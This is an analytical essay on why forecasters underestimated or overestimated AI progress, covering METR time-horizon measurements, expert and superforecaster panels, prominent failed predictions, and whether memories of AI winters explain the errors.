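METR's latest measurements appeared on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. If the week refers to the 50 percent horizon, it can't be compared directly with the panel's forecast, which is for the 80 percent horizon. But if the 80 percent horizon has also doubled every 3.6 months since May, it passed the panel's forecast within weeks and will be about 14 hours by the end of December.

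On the same assumption, it reached eight hours in the autumn of 2026. The median expert had forecast 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037.

Even forecasters who follow this measure closely have been surprised. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey and now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the 50 percent horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours, and Cotra added a few in case progress had sped up. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that a new model had already reached about 12 hours, and guessed that the figure would exceed 100 hours by December. If the working week reported in November is a 50 percent horizon, the January forecast was too low, but the March one may turn out too high.

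The year before, the surprise had been in the opposite direction. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen good arguments that the 50 percent horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, but concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than usual. The horizon had doubled about every 210 days historically and about every 135 days in 2025. The rate reported for late 2026 implies a doubling about every 110 days.

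These errors may come partly from the measure itself. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under different assumptions. The horizons could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3 if the human task times were consistently wrong. The difference between the panel's 3.4 hours and METR's 3.1 is therefore well within the possible measurement error, but a change in the doubling time from 210 days to 110 is hard to attribute to such error.

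Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend in time horizons sped up after models had passed the easy stretch, when a careful forecaster could have expected it to slow. This makes the low forecasts more excusable.

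The measure also leaves out much of what people do at work. METR's new tests included designing evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results support sceptics of test scores.

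In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly thanks to AI. They called this very unexpected, although their group is known for predicting extremely rapid progress. All of them now think that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Previously, the most optimistic of them had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

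Naam (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, horizons estimated from test scores were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. If that comparison is sound, the panel underestimated how well AI would do on METR's tasks but may not have underestimated how useful it would be in an ordinary office or laboratory.

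### Predictions that came too early

By contrast, people who volunteer predictions have mostly expected too much. Of the eleven predictions about 2025 that jessicata evaluated, eight overestimated progress and only one underestimated it. Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year. Another forecaster gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. A third expected a score of 75 percent on the test Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, but the best model scored 37.2 percent.

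Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in early 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. jessicata marked this false "in the relevant sense", refusing to count lines of code because a simple script can produce any number of them. Some readers thought Amodei had meant lines of code, though one of them still suspected he was wrong.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports similar results but adds little independent evidence. By September 2026, it had reached verdicts on five prominent forecasts and found that only the one about Olympiad gold had come true. The four misses were the predictions by Musk and Amodei, Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists, and a prediction by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

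As jessicata points out, people who make notable predictions about the near future tend to be those who expect AI to be impressive. Heads of AI companies also have an incentive to impress investors. Notable predictions are therefore a poor guide to what most experts thought. The median member of the LEAP panel expected much slower progress than the company leaders, several of whom had predicted human-level or better AI by 2026 to 2029.

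The two kinds of error also tend to be about different subjects. The tournament and the panel mostly underestimated test scores, whereas several of the boldest failed forecasts were about AI replacing workers. In 2025, one person forecast that an AI agent called Manus would take over half of all white-collar jobs once it had improved for another six months. A forecaster could have avoided both mistakes by expecting high test scores and slow changes in employment.

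Some bold forecasts were correct. Julian Schrittwieser predicted in 2025 that models would be able to work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. One model could do so in February 2026 by METR's measure, which requires a 50 percent success rate on tasks of that length.

### The reasons forecasters gave

If memories of AI winters had held the forecasts down, some forecasters should have mentioned them. The institute's summary of the Millennium Prize question groups people's reasons under seven headings, none about winters or earlier busts in AI.

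The most common historical argument was about mathematics. Many people with low forecasts pointed out that only one of the seven Millennium problems had been solved in 25 years, and that some had been open for more than a century. They also cited the two-year rule. One mathematician argued that gifted students can solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Others doubted that language models could be creative enough, and several thought the field needed entirely new designs, perhaps combining neural networks with symbolic rules.

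The two-year rule was a good reason to be cautious about the 2027 date. Unless Alpöge supplied the decisive ideas, the arguments about creativity and design were wrong about this case, and so was the Clay Institute's president, whom one expert quoted as saying in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious to these problems.

Mayland raised a milder concern about past hype. He said part of a forecaster's job is to filter out exaggeration, and he worried that he might have believed too much of the excitement about AI. But he decided he was more likely to be underestimating progress, because DeepMind was already using the technology and it would not get worse.

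The panel raised financial worries mostly on questions where they were relevant, such as how much electricity AI would use. Many people with low forecasts on that question argued that AI companies were losing too much money to keep building data centers. Others attributed the companies' high valuations to a bubble. Someone who remembers a bust might raise these concerns, but so might anyone who read a newspaper in 2025, when they appeared every week. The concerns were also about funding rather than what AI could do.

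This evidence is incomplete because the panel's first three surveys produced 1.7 million words of explanations, and a summary will leave out arguments that only a few people made. A researcher could search the full set for "winter", "expert systems" and similar terms, then check whether the people who used them gave lower forecasts and how those forecasts scored. But memories of AI winters may also influence people who don't mention them.

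### How much of the error winter memory explains

The size of the errors is the first reason to doubt that memories of AI winters caused most of them. Even with the highest estimate of the risk of a stall from AI's own history, a forecaster could justify cutting a forecast by at most 27 percent. Without that cut, the superforecasters' 2.3 percent for Olympiad gold would have been at most 3.2 percent, and the experts' 8.6 percent at most 11.8 percent. Both would still have been very low.

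The differences between groups are also the opposite of what we would expect if memories of AI winters lowered forecasts. Domain experts are more likely than superforecasters to have heard about AI winters from teachers and colleagues, and a few may have worked through one, yet they gave higher probabilities to all four AI results in the tournament. On the LEAP panel, the public knows least about the field's history and usually expects the slowest progress. For example, the median expert predicted a score of 75 percent on FrontierMath by 2030, while the median member of the public predicted 50 percent.

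The AI Digest group is the clearest counterexample. Very few of its members had been in the field long enough to remember a downturn, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, but the group still underestimated revenue by almost half. Career length also had no clear effect on forecasts in the large surveys of researchers.

Neglect of trends explains some errors better. It fits the low forecasts for Cybench and the tournament participants' failure to beat a formula. But it can't explain all the errors, because Cotra extended the trend and still forecast too low. Many who underestimated revenue had also extrapolated from growth of two- to threefold a year. Forecasters who assume the old growth rate will continue will forecast too low when growth speeds up.

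Unfamiliarity with AI probably accounts for much of the gap between superforecasters and experts in 2022. ChatGPT came out after the tournament ended, and someone who specialized in elections or wars had little reason to know how quickly language models were improving. Since then, superforecasters on the LEAP panel have changed their forecasts more than the experts have, and their dates for AGI and for eight-hour tasks are now slightly earlier than the experts' dates. People can learn about AI that quickly, but the effect of remembering an AI winter should fade over decades.

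Superforecasters probably also underestimated AI progress because they had learned their habits on slower subjects. The best forecast for most political questions is that little will change, and the no-change formula also did well in the tournament. Superforecasters expected less change than experts in both climate technology and AI, which made them more accurate about climate technology but less accurate about AI. The climate results support this explanation because memories of AI winters would not affect a forecast of the price of hydrogen.

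Skill at forecasting did not guarantee good forecasts of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* recounts that Nate Silver, best known for election forecasts, predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. According to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its own test. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions.

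In the LEAP panel's first survey, the average expert gave a 28 percent chance that AI would stay close to its 2025 abilities until 2030. Of the panel's forecasts, this looks most like fear of a winter, since other fast-improving technologies imply only a 5 to 10 percent chance of a five-year stall. The figure is rough, because panelists had to predict which description of progress the average panelist would choose in 2030. According to a note attached to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute also revised its report after a reader found an error in how it had framed a question of this type. But the same experts expected funding to grow. Their median forecast was that private investment in AI would double between 2024 and 2030, to $260 billion a year.

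Memories of past AI winters could still have lowered the forecasts by also making people doubt that impressive results would lead to further progress. The panelists who thought AI would need entirely new designs to do original mathematics were making roughly the argument that critics of expert systems made in the 1980s. Some may have learned it from that history, but they could also have easily reached the same conclusion after watching a language model make a foolish mistake. The published forecasts don't show which of these influenced each panelist.
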